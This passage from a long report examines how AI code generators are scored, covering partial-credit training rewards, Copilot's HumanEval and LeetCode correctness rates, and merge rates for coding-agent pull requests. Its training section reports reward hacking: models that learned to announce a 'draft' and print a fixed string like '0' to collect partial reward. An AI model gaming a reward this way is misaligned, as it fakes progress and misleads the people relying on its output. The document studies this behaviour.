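| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 13.1 | 6.1 | 58.1 |
| Codestral 22B | 12.3 | 4.6 | 48.5 |
| Phi-4 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 1.5 | 34.3 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| Stable-Code 3B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

These are older models, small enough to run on a single graphics card, so their scores don't show how well current leading models perform. For every model, most pass fractions were close to 0% or 100%. LeetCode accepted 38,761 of the 325,343 attempts, or 11.9%, and the nine means in the table average 12.4%. Partial credit therefore seems to have added only about half a percentage point, though the comparison is rough because the models may not have had equal numbers of attempts.

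One reason is that 63% of the unaccepted programs didn't compile, so no test ran. But even among programs with the verdict Wrong Answer, most had a recorded score of zero. Arefin attributes this to the limits of the stored results, which can't separate almost-correct programs from hopeless ones. LeetCode stops at the first failed test, and the scoring treats a missing count as zero, which would produce that pattern.

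Li, Liu and colleagues ran all the tests themselves and found a very different distribution. During the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, 47.2% of its programs had a pass fraction strictly between 0 and 1. That figure leaves out problems on which all 16 programs scored the same, which makes intermediate scores look more common than they were. It also covers only Python, where fewer errors stop a program before it runs. The two studies suggest that the measured share of nearly correct programs depends on how the judge counts passed tests, but they don't establish how often models write such programs.

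### Partial credit in training

Developers also use test results to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates programs, other software gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to generate the programs with higher rewards. Developers have to decide whether a partially correct program gets any reward.

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used four scores: −1.0 for a compile error, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for failing any test and +1.0 for passing them all. The score depends on the verdict and not on the fraction of tests passed, so a program that fails one test out of twenty gets −0.3, the same as one that fails all twenty. Among the digit-sum programs, version 4 would score higher than version 3, which passes more tests but crashes on one. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reused the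 four values. For problems without tests, it gave +1 to any program that compiled and −1 to any that didn't.

Rewarding lower grades of correctness can teach models to aim no higher. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The models learned to collect the 0.2, often by announcing a "draft" answer and then writing a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". They solved fewer problems than a related model, and far fewer on one of the two test sets.

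Partial credit is meant to give a model something to learn from when every program it writes fails. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model write several programs for the same problem and compares each program's reward with the group's average. If every program fails and failure always earns zero, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens often with weaker models. Yin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B failed all 16 attempts on 59.6% of the introductory problems in APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS. To address this, they made such problems easier by adding explanations and pseudocode based on a correct solution.

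Using the pass fraction as the reward makes the programs' rewards differ again. Suppose a group consists of digit-sum versions 1 to 4, with pass fractions of 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.6. The average is 0.35, so training makes versions 3 and 4 more likely and versions 1 and 2 less likely. This is the right result for version 3, but version 4 uses the wrong method, and version 1 is correct except for a missing colon.

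Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra signal helps. They trained three models on problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, once with an all-or-nothing reward and once with the pass fraction as the reward, with the other settings unchanged. RLOO is another training method that compares the programs in a group. The scores are percentages, averaged over 403 test problems.

| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, fraction | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, fraction |
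|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the first model improved faster at the start when it trained on pass fractions, but the lead disappeared. Pass@16 ended about two points lower in all four comparisons. Each gap amounts to fewer than ten problems, so it is safer to conclude that pass fractions brought no lasting benefit. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with pass fractions and switching to all-or-nothing scoring later.

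They traced the result to the unreliable ranking of failed programs. On the 392 problems without a fully correct program, one small training update based on pass fractions barely changed the probability that the model gave to a known correct solution, because the effects of different programs in the group tended to cancel out.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, reached the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 on contest problems, including prompts that asked it to revise its own earlier programs. Their reward is the share of tests passed before the first failure, squared. A program that fails on the sixth of ten tests earns 0.25, and one that fails only on the last earns 0.81. They compared this with a linear reward and with an all-or-nothing one, using single attempts on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems:

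| Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

The all-or-nothing reward hardly improved the model, so it is unclear whether partial credit was unusually good here or the alternative unusually weak. The studies also differ in their training problems, prompts and starting models. Stopping at the first failed test may also matter, because it can be useful in a reward even though it is a defect in a measurement. On `has_close_elements`, `return True` would earn 4/7 under a plain pass fraction but only (1/7)², or about 0.02, under the squared reward, because passes after the first failure don't count. However, this makes the reward depend on the order of the tests. Version 3 of the digit-sum program would earn 0.64 with −47 as the last test and nothing with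 −47 as the first.

For agents that modify existing software, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) combines the two approaches. The reward is the share of checks on the requested changes that pass, so an attempt that passes 3 of 12 earns 0.25. But an attempt that breaks any existing behaviour earns zero, even if it passes all 12 checks and fails only one of 100 tests of that behaviour.

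## How often was Copilot's code valid and correct on the HumanEval problems?

Yetiştiren and two colleagues graded Copilot's solutions to all 164 HumanEval problems. Thirteen months later, they and a fourth researcher repeated the test with a newer version of Copilot and two rival tools, and they published the comparison in 2023. Copilot uses different models today, so both sets of results are out of date, but later papers still quote them.

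### How the team ran the experiment

The first run used Copilot version 1.7.4421, which was built on a production version of Codex different from the one Chen and colleagues had tested. For each problem, a researcher opened a Python file containing the function's name, parameters and docstring (the description at the top of a Python function, here usually with worked examples) and had Copilot complete the function without further hints. The researchers did this step by hand and used scripts to run the tests.

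Copilot could give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers generated one solution per problem and saved it for grading. For 15 problems, Copilot suggested nothing on its own, so they opened a panel that lists up to ten suggestions and took the top one. In other cases, Copilot suggested the function one line at a time, and each accepted line could influence the next.

Copilot also sometimes needed more than one step to finish a program. For problem 107, which is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number, Copilot's function called two helper functions that didn't exist yet. Copilot wrote them when the researcher moved to a new line. The complete program passed every test, but the first function would have crashed without the helpers.

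The team ran each program with the Python 3.8 interpreter and counted it as valid only if it raised no errors. They counted a program as incorrect if it was invalid or passed none of its tests.

### The 2022 results

| Outcome | Programs | Share of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 28.7% |
| Partially correct | 84 | 51.2% |
| Valid but incorrect | 19 | 11.6% |
| Invalid | 14 | 8.5% |

The first three rows add up to 150 valid programs, or 91.5%. Only 47 of those 150 (31%) passed every test, so a program that ran without an error was still more likely to be incorrect than correct.

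With one attempt at each of 164 problems, the 28.7% correct rate is not very precise; its 95% confidence interval is roughly 22% to 36%. Yetistiren and colleagues note that their rate is consistent with the 28.8% that Chen and colleagues measured for Codex, but with an interval this wide, agreement to a tenth of a percentage point is partly luck.

The partially correct programs varied widely in how many tests they passed:

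| Share of tests passed | Programs | Share of the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 75%, less than 100% | 11 | 13.1% |
| More than 50%, up to 75% | 24 | 28.6% |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | 30 | 35.7% |
| More than 0%, up to 25% | 19 | 22.6% |

Of the 84 partially correct programs, 49 passed no more than half of their tests. The mean pass fraction was 54% across all 164 problems, including the 47 with correct programs, and works out at about 49% for the partially correct programs alone. Some of the passes came from functions that only returned a constant, though the paper doesn't give their number.

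The team also asked an OpenAI model to estimate how each program's running time would grow with input size. It rated 41 of the 47 correct programs as efficient as the human-written reference solutions and the other six as more efficient. The paper reports no timings to check these estimates against.

### What the 91.5% measures

By Yetistiren and colleagues' account, 91.5% is the rate of execution validity, and every program in the sample was syntactically valid. They counted runtime errors as invalid, and they state that all the errors they found occurred at run time and none came from wrong syntax. Later papers sometimes describe the 91.5% as a rate of syntactic validity. For example, *Unveiling ChatGPT's Usage in Open Source Projects* (Tufano, Mastropaolo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the success rate in generating "syntactically valid code".

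The most common error was the one in version 3 of the digit-sum program, which passes a minus sign to Python's `int` function. Other programs used list positions that didn't exist, combined incompatible types or called themselves without end.

Problem 123 shows how a program with flawless syntax can be invalid. It asks for the odd numbers in a Collatz sequence, which halves each even number and replaces each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1 until it reaches 1. Copilot's entire answer was one line:

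```python
return [n] + get_odd_collatz(3 * n + 1) if n % 2 == 1 else get_odd_collatz(n // 2)
```

A parser accepts this line, but the function never checks whether it has reached 1, so it calls itself until Python stops it with an error.

In their second paper, Yetiştiren and colleagues attribute some of the 14 invalid programs from the first run to syntax errors, which contradicts their 2022 paper. They also say that the endless recursion in problem 123 causes a compilation error, although Python compiles that code successfully. The 2022 statement is more explicit and probably more reliable. The team published its materials, so running the saved programs through a parser should settle the question.

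Reading 91.5% as the share of Copilot's programs that parsed would mislead people comparing studies. It would imply that about one in twelve programs failed to parse, making Copilot look worse at syntax than GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo's code parsed about 97% of the time, but it solved about 4% of the introductory APPS problems.

Counting runtime errors as invalid also hides some partial successes. Problem 137 asks for the larger of two values, which may be numbers or numbers written as text. The newer Copilot's program returns `None` if the values are equal and otherwise calls Python's `max` function. This works for two ordinary numbers but raises an error when one value is a number and the other is text. The program gives the right answer to two of the four examples in the prompt, but the team classed it as invalid, so it scored zero.

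*Developer Experiences with a Contextualized AI Coding Assistant* (Pinto, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2023) accurately quotes the share of correct code as 28.7%, but gives it as 27.8% in the next paragraph.

### The 2023 comparison

For the second run, the team used Copilot 1.70.8099, the January 2023 version of Amazon CodeWhisperer (an assistant similar to Copilot) and the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They ran the programs with Python 3.10.10. They used Copilot and CodeWhisperer in an editor and ChatGPT in a browser, where they told it to generate code from the prompts that would follow, then pasted the prompts one by one into a single conversation. The tools weren't tested under identical conditions, because earlier problems and answers could influence ChatGPT's later answers.

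The table also includes the first Copilot run and an earlier CodeWhisperer run from November 2022. All figures are percentages.

| | Copilot, first run | Copilot, second run | CodeWhisperer, Nov 2022 | CodeWhisperer, Jan 2023 | ChatGPT, Jan 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 91.5 | 91.5 | 95.1 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Correct | 28.7 | 46.3 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 65.2 |
| Partially correct | 51.2 | 23.2 | 30.5 | 40.2 | 22.6 |
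| Incorrect | 20.1 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 28.7 | 12.2 |
| Mean pass fraction | 53.6 | 59.9 | 36.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 |

Validity barely distinguished these tools. In the second run, the three tools were within five valid programs of each other, but the number of correct programs ranged from 51 to 107. The November version of CodeWhisperer had the highest validity in the table and the lowest rate of correct programs. It often generated functions that only returned a default value such as zero, `False` or an empty list, and such functions are unlikely to crash.

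The older and newer versions of Copilot each produced 150 valid programs and 14 invalid ones. The number of correct programs rose from 47 to 76, but the number of incorrect programs also rose, from 33 to 50. These incorrect totals include the 14 invalid programs, so the number of valid but incorrect programs almost doubled, from 19 to 36. One cause was that the newer version often suggested only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. A function containing only `pass` runs without an error but fails almost any test. Copilot gave this answer to problem 129, which has a long description and asks for the smallest path through a grid of numbers.

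The newer version produced more programs that passed every test and more that failed completely, with fewer in between. This explains why the number of solved problems rose by 62% while the mean pass fraction rose by only 12%. The 62% is the increase in problems for which every test passed, although the paper's summary describes it as an increase in passed unit tests. The partially correct programs were somewhat better than before, with 23 of 38 passing more than half of their tests, compared with 35 of 84 in the first run.

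Although the validity rates were equal, the two versions of Copilot produced invalid programs for mostly different problems. Ten of the 14 programs that had been invalid became valid, so about ten others must have become invalid. Some of these were for problems that the older version had solved, and the usual cause was a missing import, the line that makes a library's functions available.

Copilot solved 47 problems in the first run and 76 in the second. It failed 17 of the original 47 the second time, so it must have solved 46 new ones. If the two versions had been equally good, a split as uneven as 46 gains to 17 losses would occur less than once in a thousand times, so chance doesn't explain the improvement. But the 17 losses show that a single attempt is weak evidence of whether Copilot can solve a particular problem. The researchers saw it answer a problem almost correctly on one try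 and with only `pass` on another.

The team also checked the code with SonarQube, a tool that scans programs for suspicious patterns without running them. It reported a bug in three of Copilot's programs, one of CodeWhisperer's and two of ChatGPT's. But 88 of Copilot's programs, 113 of CodeWhisperer's and 57 of ChatGPT's failed at least one test. SonarQube has no access to the specification, so it can't detect when tidy code computes the wrong thing.

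### Removing the description or the name

In both studies the researchers also changed the prompts to find out which parts the tools relied on. They first removed the docstring, leaving only the function's name and parameters. In a separate experiment they kept the docstring and replaced the name with "foo". The results are again percentages:

| Tool | Prompt | Valid | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
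|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, first run | No docstring | 79.3 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 53.7 |
| Copilot, first run | "foo" | 84.2 | 26.8 | 40.2 | 33.0 |
| Copilot, second run | No docstring | 78.0 | 20.1 | 26.8 | 53.1 |
| Copilot, second run | "foo" | 93.9 | 42.1 | 26.8 | 31.1 |
| CodeWhisperer, Jan 2023 | No docstring | 78.0 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 55.5 |
| CodeWhisperer, Jan 2023 | "foo" | 89.6 | 27.4 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
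| ChatGPT, Jan 2023 | No docstring | 76.8 | 22.0 | 27.4 | 50.6 |
| ChatGPT, Jan 2023 | "foo" | 92.7 | 61.6 | 25.6 | 12.8 |

The 2022 paper gives two figures for the share of partially correct programs in the "foo" experiment. The figure is 51.2% in one passage and the conclusion, the same as in the original experiment, but 40.2% in the results table and another passage. The 40.2% figure is almost certainly right, because the table's percentages add up to 100%, while the passage with 51.2% lists 26.8% correct and 19.7% incorrect, for a total of only 97.7%.

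Every tool did much worse without the docstring, which describes the problem, and the differences between the tools almost disappeared. ChatGPT solved 31 more problems than the newer Copilot with the full prompt, but only three more without the docstring.

Some of these failures were due to missing information rather than poor programming, because the tests still checked requirements that the tool had never received. Problem 72's function, `will_it_fly`, takes two parameters, `q` and `w`, and should return `True` if `q` is a list that reads the same in both directions and its sum is no more than `w`. Nobody could work that out from the names. Copilot compared `q` with `w` in the first run, and ChatGPT produced no code in the second. Other names, such as those for searching a string or comparing characters, contained enough information for the tools to succeed.

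Changing the name to "foo" had a much smaller effect. In the first run, Copilot solved 44 problems instead of 47, a difference that could easily come from variation in its answers. In the second run, all three tools solved six or seven fewer problems, which makes a small real effect more likely. The effect on the validity of Copilot's code is unclear, because the rate fell from 91.5% to 84.2% in the first run but rose to 93.9% in the second.

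A function's name can also mislead Copilot. Problem 99's function, `closest_integer`, receives a number written as text. With that original name, Copilot assumed the input was an ordinary number, but when the function was called "foo", it followed the description and handled text. A meaningful name helped in problem 79, which the older Copilot solved when the function was called `decimal_to_binary` but not when it was called "foo". The researchers recommend both a full description and a meaningful name, with priority given to the description, which their results support.

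### Other runs and later versions

Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022) independently tested Copilot on HumanEval in *Piloting Copilot and Codex*. They sent automated requests directly to Copilot's service, with no context beyond the prompt, the file's name and the language. Copilot solved 31.1% of the problems with one attempt each, well within the interval around the earlier 28.7%. Replacing the function's name with random letters lowered the rate only to 30.5%, which also agrees with the small effect of "foo".

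However, their result without the description was much lower, at 8.5% compared with the 19.5% that Yetistiren and colleagues found. The gap is probably too large to be chance. Yetistiren and colleagues worked in an editor and had saved each problem's reference solution and tests in the same folder as the prompt. Copilot could draw on other files in a project, so one possible explanation is that it used these. Neither paper tests whether it did.

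Small additions to the file affected Copilot's correct rate more than the function's name did. When Döderlein and colleagues added standard header lines, which tell the computer how to run and read the file, the rate fell to 17.1%. Adding an author's name lowered it to between 17.7% and 22.0%, even when the name was that of Python's creator. None of their 18 changes to the prompt raised the rate, and ten lowered it significantly. A rate of about 30% therefore reflects the exact prompts used as much as Copilot itself.

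Correctness also depended on the temperature setting, which GitHub chose and Copilot's users couldn't see. When Döderlein and colleagues tested a Codex model directly, it solved 22.4% of the problems at its default temperature and 38.8% at a temperature of 0.2.

No later study seems to have repeated the full set of validity and correctness measurements with a newer Copilot. Shang and co-authors (2024) ran Copilot on HumanEval and two other benchmarks, but they were looking for code that ran slowly. A 2026 review by Garousi, Tüzün and colleagues still lists the January 2023 correct rates among its evidence.

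Copilot has changed a great deal since then. By 2024 it was based on GPT-4, according to *You still have to study* (2024). *Programming with AI* (2024) lists a pass@1 of 87.2% on HumanEval for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, far above either of Copilot's published rates. In *SyclKittens* (2026), a study of code for graphics processors, Copilot ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model could submit its code for evaluation up to 20 times within an hour and revise it between submissions, a very different process from accepting one suggestion in an editor.

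Li, Ko and colleagues found that, outside Copilot, both of those models solved more than 93% of the HumanEval+ problems with single attempts. Copilot's prompts and settings could make its own rates higher or lower, but these results make it very unlikely that a current Copilot running either model would solve only 46% of the original problems. Because of contamination, a new run would also be a weaker measure of programming ability than the first one was.

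## How do Copilot's rates change with language, difficulty and kind of task?

HumanEval consists of short Python functions, so Copilot's rates on it may not hold for other languages or harder work. Several teams have tested this using LeetCode, which accepts solutions to the same problem in many languages and labels each problem easy, medium or hard. An easy problem should take a person less than 15 minutes and a hard one more than 40, though the label seems to be the problem author's own judgement.

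### Language

Nguyen and Nadi picked 33 LeetCode problems at random and asked Copilot to solve each one in four languages. They submitted only the first complete suggestion each time, for a total of 132 programs.

| Result | Java | Python | C | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 19 (57.6%) | 14 (42.4%) | 13 (39.4%) | 9 (27.3%) |
| Wrong answer | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Time limit exceeded | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
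| Compile error | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Runtime error | 1 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Partially correct | 11 (33.3%) | 13 (39.4%) | 9 (27.3%) | 11 (33.3%) |

The last row overlaps with the verdicts above it.

Java, Python and JavaScript had 12 wrong answers each. Java had ten more accepted programs than JavaScript because JavaScript had ten more runtime errors. C and JavaScript each had 11 programs that failed with a compile or runtime error, but eight of the C programs failed at compilation, before any test ran. The validity rate, meaning the share of programs with neither kind of error, was 97% for Java, 85% for Python and 67% for both C and JavaScript. These rates are upper limits because LeetCode stops at the first failed test and can miss a later crash.

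Some of the crashes came from Copilot's design at the time. Its developers told Nguyen and Nadi that suggestions were not meant to include helper functions, so the `dfs` helper in the successful Java solution to the grid problem was unintended. A programmer working in an editor could have had Copilot add the missing helper, as Yetistiren and colleagues did for the palindrome problem.

Copilot also used different methods in different languages. One problem is to split a whole number into smaller ones with the largest possible product. In Java and JavaScript, Copilot wrote a short loop that passed all 50 tests. In Python it wrote 43 `if` statements, each with the answer for one input, which passed 17.

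With only 33 problems, small differences between languages mean little. Copilot solved 12 problems in Java but not in JavaScript, and two in JavaScript but not in Java, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Its lead in Java over Python could be chance, since it solved seven problems in Java but not in Python, and two in Python but not in Java. The Python rate is close to GitHub's internal result of 43% on the first try.

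In *GitHub Copilot*, Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024) automated the procedure and ran it on 1,760 problems in Java, C++, Python and Rust. Their script put each problem's description in a comment above LeetCode's solution template, opened Copilot's list of alternative suggestions and submitted every one. They made more than 50,000 submissions over two months. If Copilot suggested nothing in five tries, they left the problem out of that language's results.

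| | Java | C++ | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a suggestion | 1,735 | 1,751 | 1,284 | 1,511 |
| Problems without one | 5 | 7 | 469 | 246 |
| First suggestion correct | 59.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% | 45.1% |
| At least one suggestion correct | 76.7% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, with unanswered problems as failures | 76.5% | 74.2% | 50.5% | 57.5% |

The fourth row is calculated from the paper's counts. The paper reports slightly lower percentages, from 75.7% for Java to 62.2% for Rust, because it averages the three difficulty levels without weighting each by its number of problems.

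Python's result depends on whether the 469 unanswered problems are excluded or counted as failures. If they are excluded, Python ranks third, and its first suggestions are only about four points behind Java's. If they count as failures, Python ranks last. Excluding them also leaves an easier set of problems, because Copilot gave no Python answer to 43% of the hard problems but only 16% of the easy ones. A programmer who gets no suggestion has not received correct code, so the last row of the table is the better guide to what a Python user could expect.

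In *Assessing and Analyzing the Correctness of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions* (2025), Mo, Wang and colleagues reported rates of 57.7% in Java, 54.1% in JavaScript, 41.0% in Python and 29.7% in C across all 2,033 LeetCode problems. JavaScript's rate was twice what Nguyen and Nadi had found, so it may have come last in their study because of the missing helpers or the older version of Copilot rather than the language.

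Java came first in all three studies. The amount of public code in a language could explain why Rust did worse than Java, but not why Python did, since Python is among the most common languages on GitHub. Siroš and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that much of the public Python code comes from beginners, and that Python allows more ways to write the same program, which makes its patterns harder to learn.

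### Difficulty and topic

In every language, Copilot solved a smaller share of the harder problems. In the results from Siroš and colleagues, the first number in each cell is the percentage of problems that Copilot's first suggestion solved, and the second is the percentage that any of its suggestions solved. Both exclude problems for which Copilot made no suggestions.

| Difficulty | Java | C++ | Python | Rust |
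|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79.5 / 91.6 | 80.1 / 91.6 | 69.8 / 83.7 | 73.5 / 89.5 |
| Medium | 61.2 / 78.9 | 59.1 / 77.3 | 57.6 / 68.3 | 39.6 / 66.5 |
| Hard | 36.7 / 56.4 | 32.6 / 51.1 | 27.9 / 48.8 | 15.2 / 30.7 |

Language matters more as problems get harder. For first suggestions, Copilot's rate in Rust was within seven percentage points of its rate in Java on easy problems, but less than half of it on hard ones. Copilot's rate also fell with difficulty in Nguyen and Nadi's smaller sample. It solved all four easy problems in all four languages, but succeeded in only 27 of 68 attempts at medium problems (40%) and 12 of 48 at hard ones (25%).

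Mo and colleagues report that Copilot solved 89.3% of easy problems, 72.1% of medium ones and 43.4% of hard ones. These rates are well above those they report for single languages, so Mo and colleagues probably counted a problem as solved if Copilot got it right in any of the four languages.

Copilot's success rate also varies with a problem's topic, and not only because some topics are harder. Siroš and colleagues group their results by LeetCode's topic labels. Copilot solved 46.6% of the problems labelled "enumeration", which involve checking many candidate answers and had an average difficulty of medium. It solved 78.2% of those labelled "monotonic stack", a standard technique for processing a list, although they were harder on average. One possible reason is that public code contains many similar solutions to problems that have a well-known technique.

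The lowest rate in that breakdown, 34.2% for "tree" problems, is partly due to the experiment's setup, because most of those problems include diagrams and the script passed only the text to Copilot. The highest rate, 95.8% for "bucket sort", comes from just six problems in four languages.

Mo and colleagues found that Copilot's rates ranged from 49.5% to 90.1% by topic. Graph problems were the hardest in C and Python, while problems involving heaps (structures for finding the smallest or largest item quickly) and prefix sums (running totals of a list) were the hardest in Java and JavaScript. The team also sorted the causes of incorrect suggestions into 17 types.

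### Why the LeetCode rates disagree

Published rates for Copilot's Python on LeetCode range from 34% to 69%. The lowest comes from Döderlein and colleagues, who tested Copilot's first suggestions on 300 problems, 100 at each difficulty level. They found rates of 33.7% for Python, 45.3% for C++ and 46.3% for Java.

Much of the range comes from differences in how the studies count successes. Siroš and colleagues' rate of 69.0% counts a problem as solved if any of Copilot's suggestions passes. Counting only first suggestions lowers the rate to 55.4%, and also treating unanswered problems as failures lowers it to 40.6%, close to Nguyen and Nadi's 42.4%. The two studies' Java rates are also close, at 59.8% and 57.6%. Mo and colleagues' rates of 41.0% and 57.7% fit the same pattern, though the comparison is fair only if they also counted one suggestion per problem in each language.

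The rate rises further if a problem counts as solved when Copilot gives a correct suggestion in any language. Mo and colleagues found that 70.0% of problems met this standard, far above the rate for any single language. Nguyen and Nadi found the same for 23 of 33 problems, also 70%. These figures overstate how often Copilot helps someone who needs a program in a particular language.

The mix of easy and hard questions explains little of the gap between the two studies. Hard problems made up a third of Döderlein and colleagues' set and about a quarter of the larger one. Giving the three difficulty levels equal weight in Siroš and colleagues' results lowers the first-suggestion rate for Java only from 59.9% to 59.1%, which still leaves a gap of about 13 points.

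A newer version of Copilot could account for that gap, and so could the prompts, because Döderlein and colleagues didn't use an editor and the other two teams did. Nguyen and Nadi found a high Java rate with an early version, which seems to favour the second explanation, but the 95% interval around that rate is wide, from about 41% to 73%. Siroš and colleagues attribute better performance to the larger dataset, but a larger sample makes a rate more precise and doesn't tend to raise it.

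Looking at more of Copilot's suggestions helps less than you might expect from their number. Copilot offered about nine suggestions per Java problem, yet for 23% of the problems none was correct. As with Codex on HumanEval, the suggestions for a given problem tend to be all correct or all wrong. The first suggestion was usually the best choice in Java and C++, but on medium-difficulty Rust problems the second was correct more often (361 times against 320).

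### Public solutions in the training data

Contamination may also have raised the LeetCode rates, since many solutions are public. Pinto and colleagues suggest that this is why Copilot solved 42% of Nguyen and Nadi's Python problems but only 28.7% of the newly written HumanEval problems. However, different teams measured the two rates on different problems, and the difference could be due to chance, since the 42% is only 14 of 33 problems.

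Döderlein and colleagues found that Copilot solved 33.7% of the LeetCode problems in Python and 31.1% of HumanEval. These scores don't suggest a large advantage for published problems, but memorized solutions could still have helped on LeetCode, because its medium and hard problems are probably more difficult than most of HumanEval.

Siroš and colleagues found more direct evidence. For five problems, Copilot's Python output contained links to LeetCode pages, though the prompts had none. In one case the code began with many comments repeating the address of a discussion about a Java solution. The links didn't work, but they show that the model had learned to associate these problem descriptions with LeetCode, though not that it copied a solution. We can't estimate the total overlap from these five problems out of 1,760, because a model can reproduce a solution without including a link.

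A better test would compare problems of the same difficulty published before and after the model's training cutoff. A sharp drop on the newer problems would suggest that successes on the older ones relied on memory. Siroš and colleagues' public results partly allow this comparison, because they include each problem's LeetCode number and newer problems generally have higher numbers. The cutoff date is harder to establish because, as Nguyen and Nadi point out, Copilot's exact training data is unknown.

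### Scientific programs and changes to existing code

Copilot's first suggestion was correct 70% to 80% of the time on easy LeetCode problems. Of the LeetCode results, these are the closest to what a student might see on exercises in a first programming course. A LeetCode problem comes with a complete description and requires a single function, and other kinds of programming need other definitions of success.

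In *Evaluating AI-Generated Code for C++, Fortran, Go, Java, Julia, MATLAB, Python, R*, Diehl, Nader and colleagues (2024) tested scientific programs generated by ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0. They did not test Copilot, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. They recorded whether each program compiled, whether it ran without errors and whether its result was right. When a program failed to compile or crashed, they often repaired it by hand before judging its result, so a program counted as correct may have needed repair.

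The first task was to compute the area under a sine curve between two points. All nine ChatGPT 3.5 programs gave the expected answer, −0.5, after the Fortran program was repaired. With ChatGPT 4.0, only the C++ program passed. The others returned 3.5 because they counted area below the axis as positive. Diehl and colleagues marked this as wrong, but their prompt asked for the "area", which can't be negative, and 3.5 is the total area between the curve and the axis. The newer model's low score came largely from an ambiguous prompt.

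The second task was a conjugate gradient solver, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, and 16 of 18 programs were correct. The third was to simulate heat flow along a line, with the work divided among several processors. Only 11 of 21 programs were correct, and repairing some of the others required knowledge of the parallel programming library. The team tested each program very little. For the solver, they checked one system of two equations, so a program could pass and still fail on larger systems. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, as Claude Opus 5's results on Hamdi and colleagues' engineering tasks show.

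*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) compared how students changed existing code with and without Copilot. Their code passed an average of 6.30 automated tests with Copilot and 4.20 without it. These results reflect the students' work as well as Copilot's, because students could reject bad suggestions, ask again or write the code themselves. The averages also don't show how many students completed the whole task.

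### Copilot's recent completions and pull requests

GitHub has replaced the models behind Copilot's completions several times since the LeetCode studies. It runs more than 4,000 offline tests on models for Copilot, and for edit suggestions its engineers also try each candidate model before a trial with a small share of users. But the gains reported in GitHub's *The road to better completions*, such as a 12% higher acceptance rate, can't be compared with the LeetCode rates because they measure what programmers keep, not whether the code passes tests.

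There is more public data on Copilot's coding agent, which became available in May 2025. A programmer assigns it a task, and it works on a copy of the project and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. The project's maintainers can discuss the pull request, merge it into the code or close it, and researchers can count how many are merged.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Maintainers merged 2,139 of Copilot's 4,970 pull requests (43.0%), the lowest rate of the five. OpenAI Codex, now the name of a coding agent, had the highest rate, at 82.6%.

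Copilot's merge rate in that study counts pull requests that were still open as not merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) analysed the same number of pull requests and found that an unusually high share of Copilot's were still open. Excluding open pull requests would raise Copilot's rate.

The agents also differ in who merges their pull requests. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Merged, Not Measured* that Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so another person has to merge them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open them from the account of the person using the agent, who usually merges them too. Codex's lead over Copilot is therefore partly due to users approving their own pull requests.

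In March 2026, Stephen Toub of Microsoft published ten months of results from dotnet/runtime, the large project at the core of the company's .NET software. Of 878 pull requests by Copilot's agent, maintainers had merged 535 and closed 253 without merging, and 90 were still open. Toub excludes the open requests and reports a success rate of 67.9%. Including them in the total, as Ehsani and colleagues do, gives 60.9%. The rate across seven Microsoft projects, excluding open requests, was 68.6%.

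The two studies also give rates for different kinds of change, in per cent:

| Kind of change | Copilot in many projects (open requests count as unmerged) | Copilot in dotnet/runtime (open requests left out) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 61 | 68.1 |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour) | 48 | 69.7 |
| Bug fixes | 42 | 69.4 |
| New features | 38 | 64.5 |
| Tests | 37 | 75.6 |
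| Performance | 27 | 54.5 |

Of these kinds of task, performance work had the lowest rate in both studies. The studies differ most on tests. The Microsoft team often had the agent write tests and gave it guidelines, such as not to check the exact wording of error messages, which may be in another language on another computer. After the team added these guidelines, reviewers had to delete or heavily modify fewer of the agent's tests.

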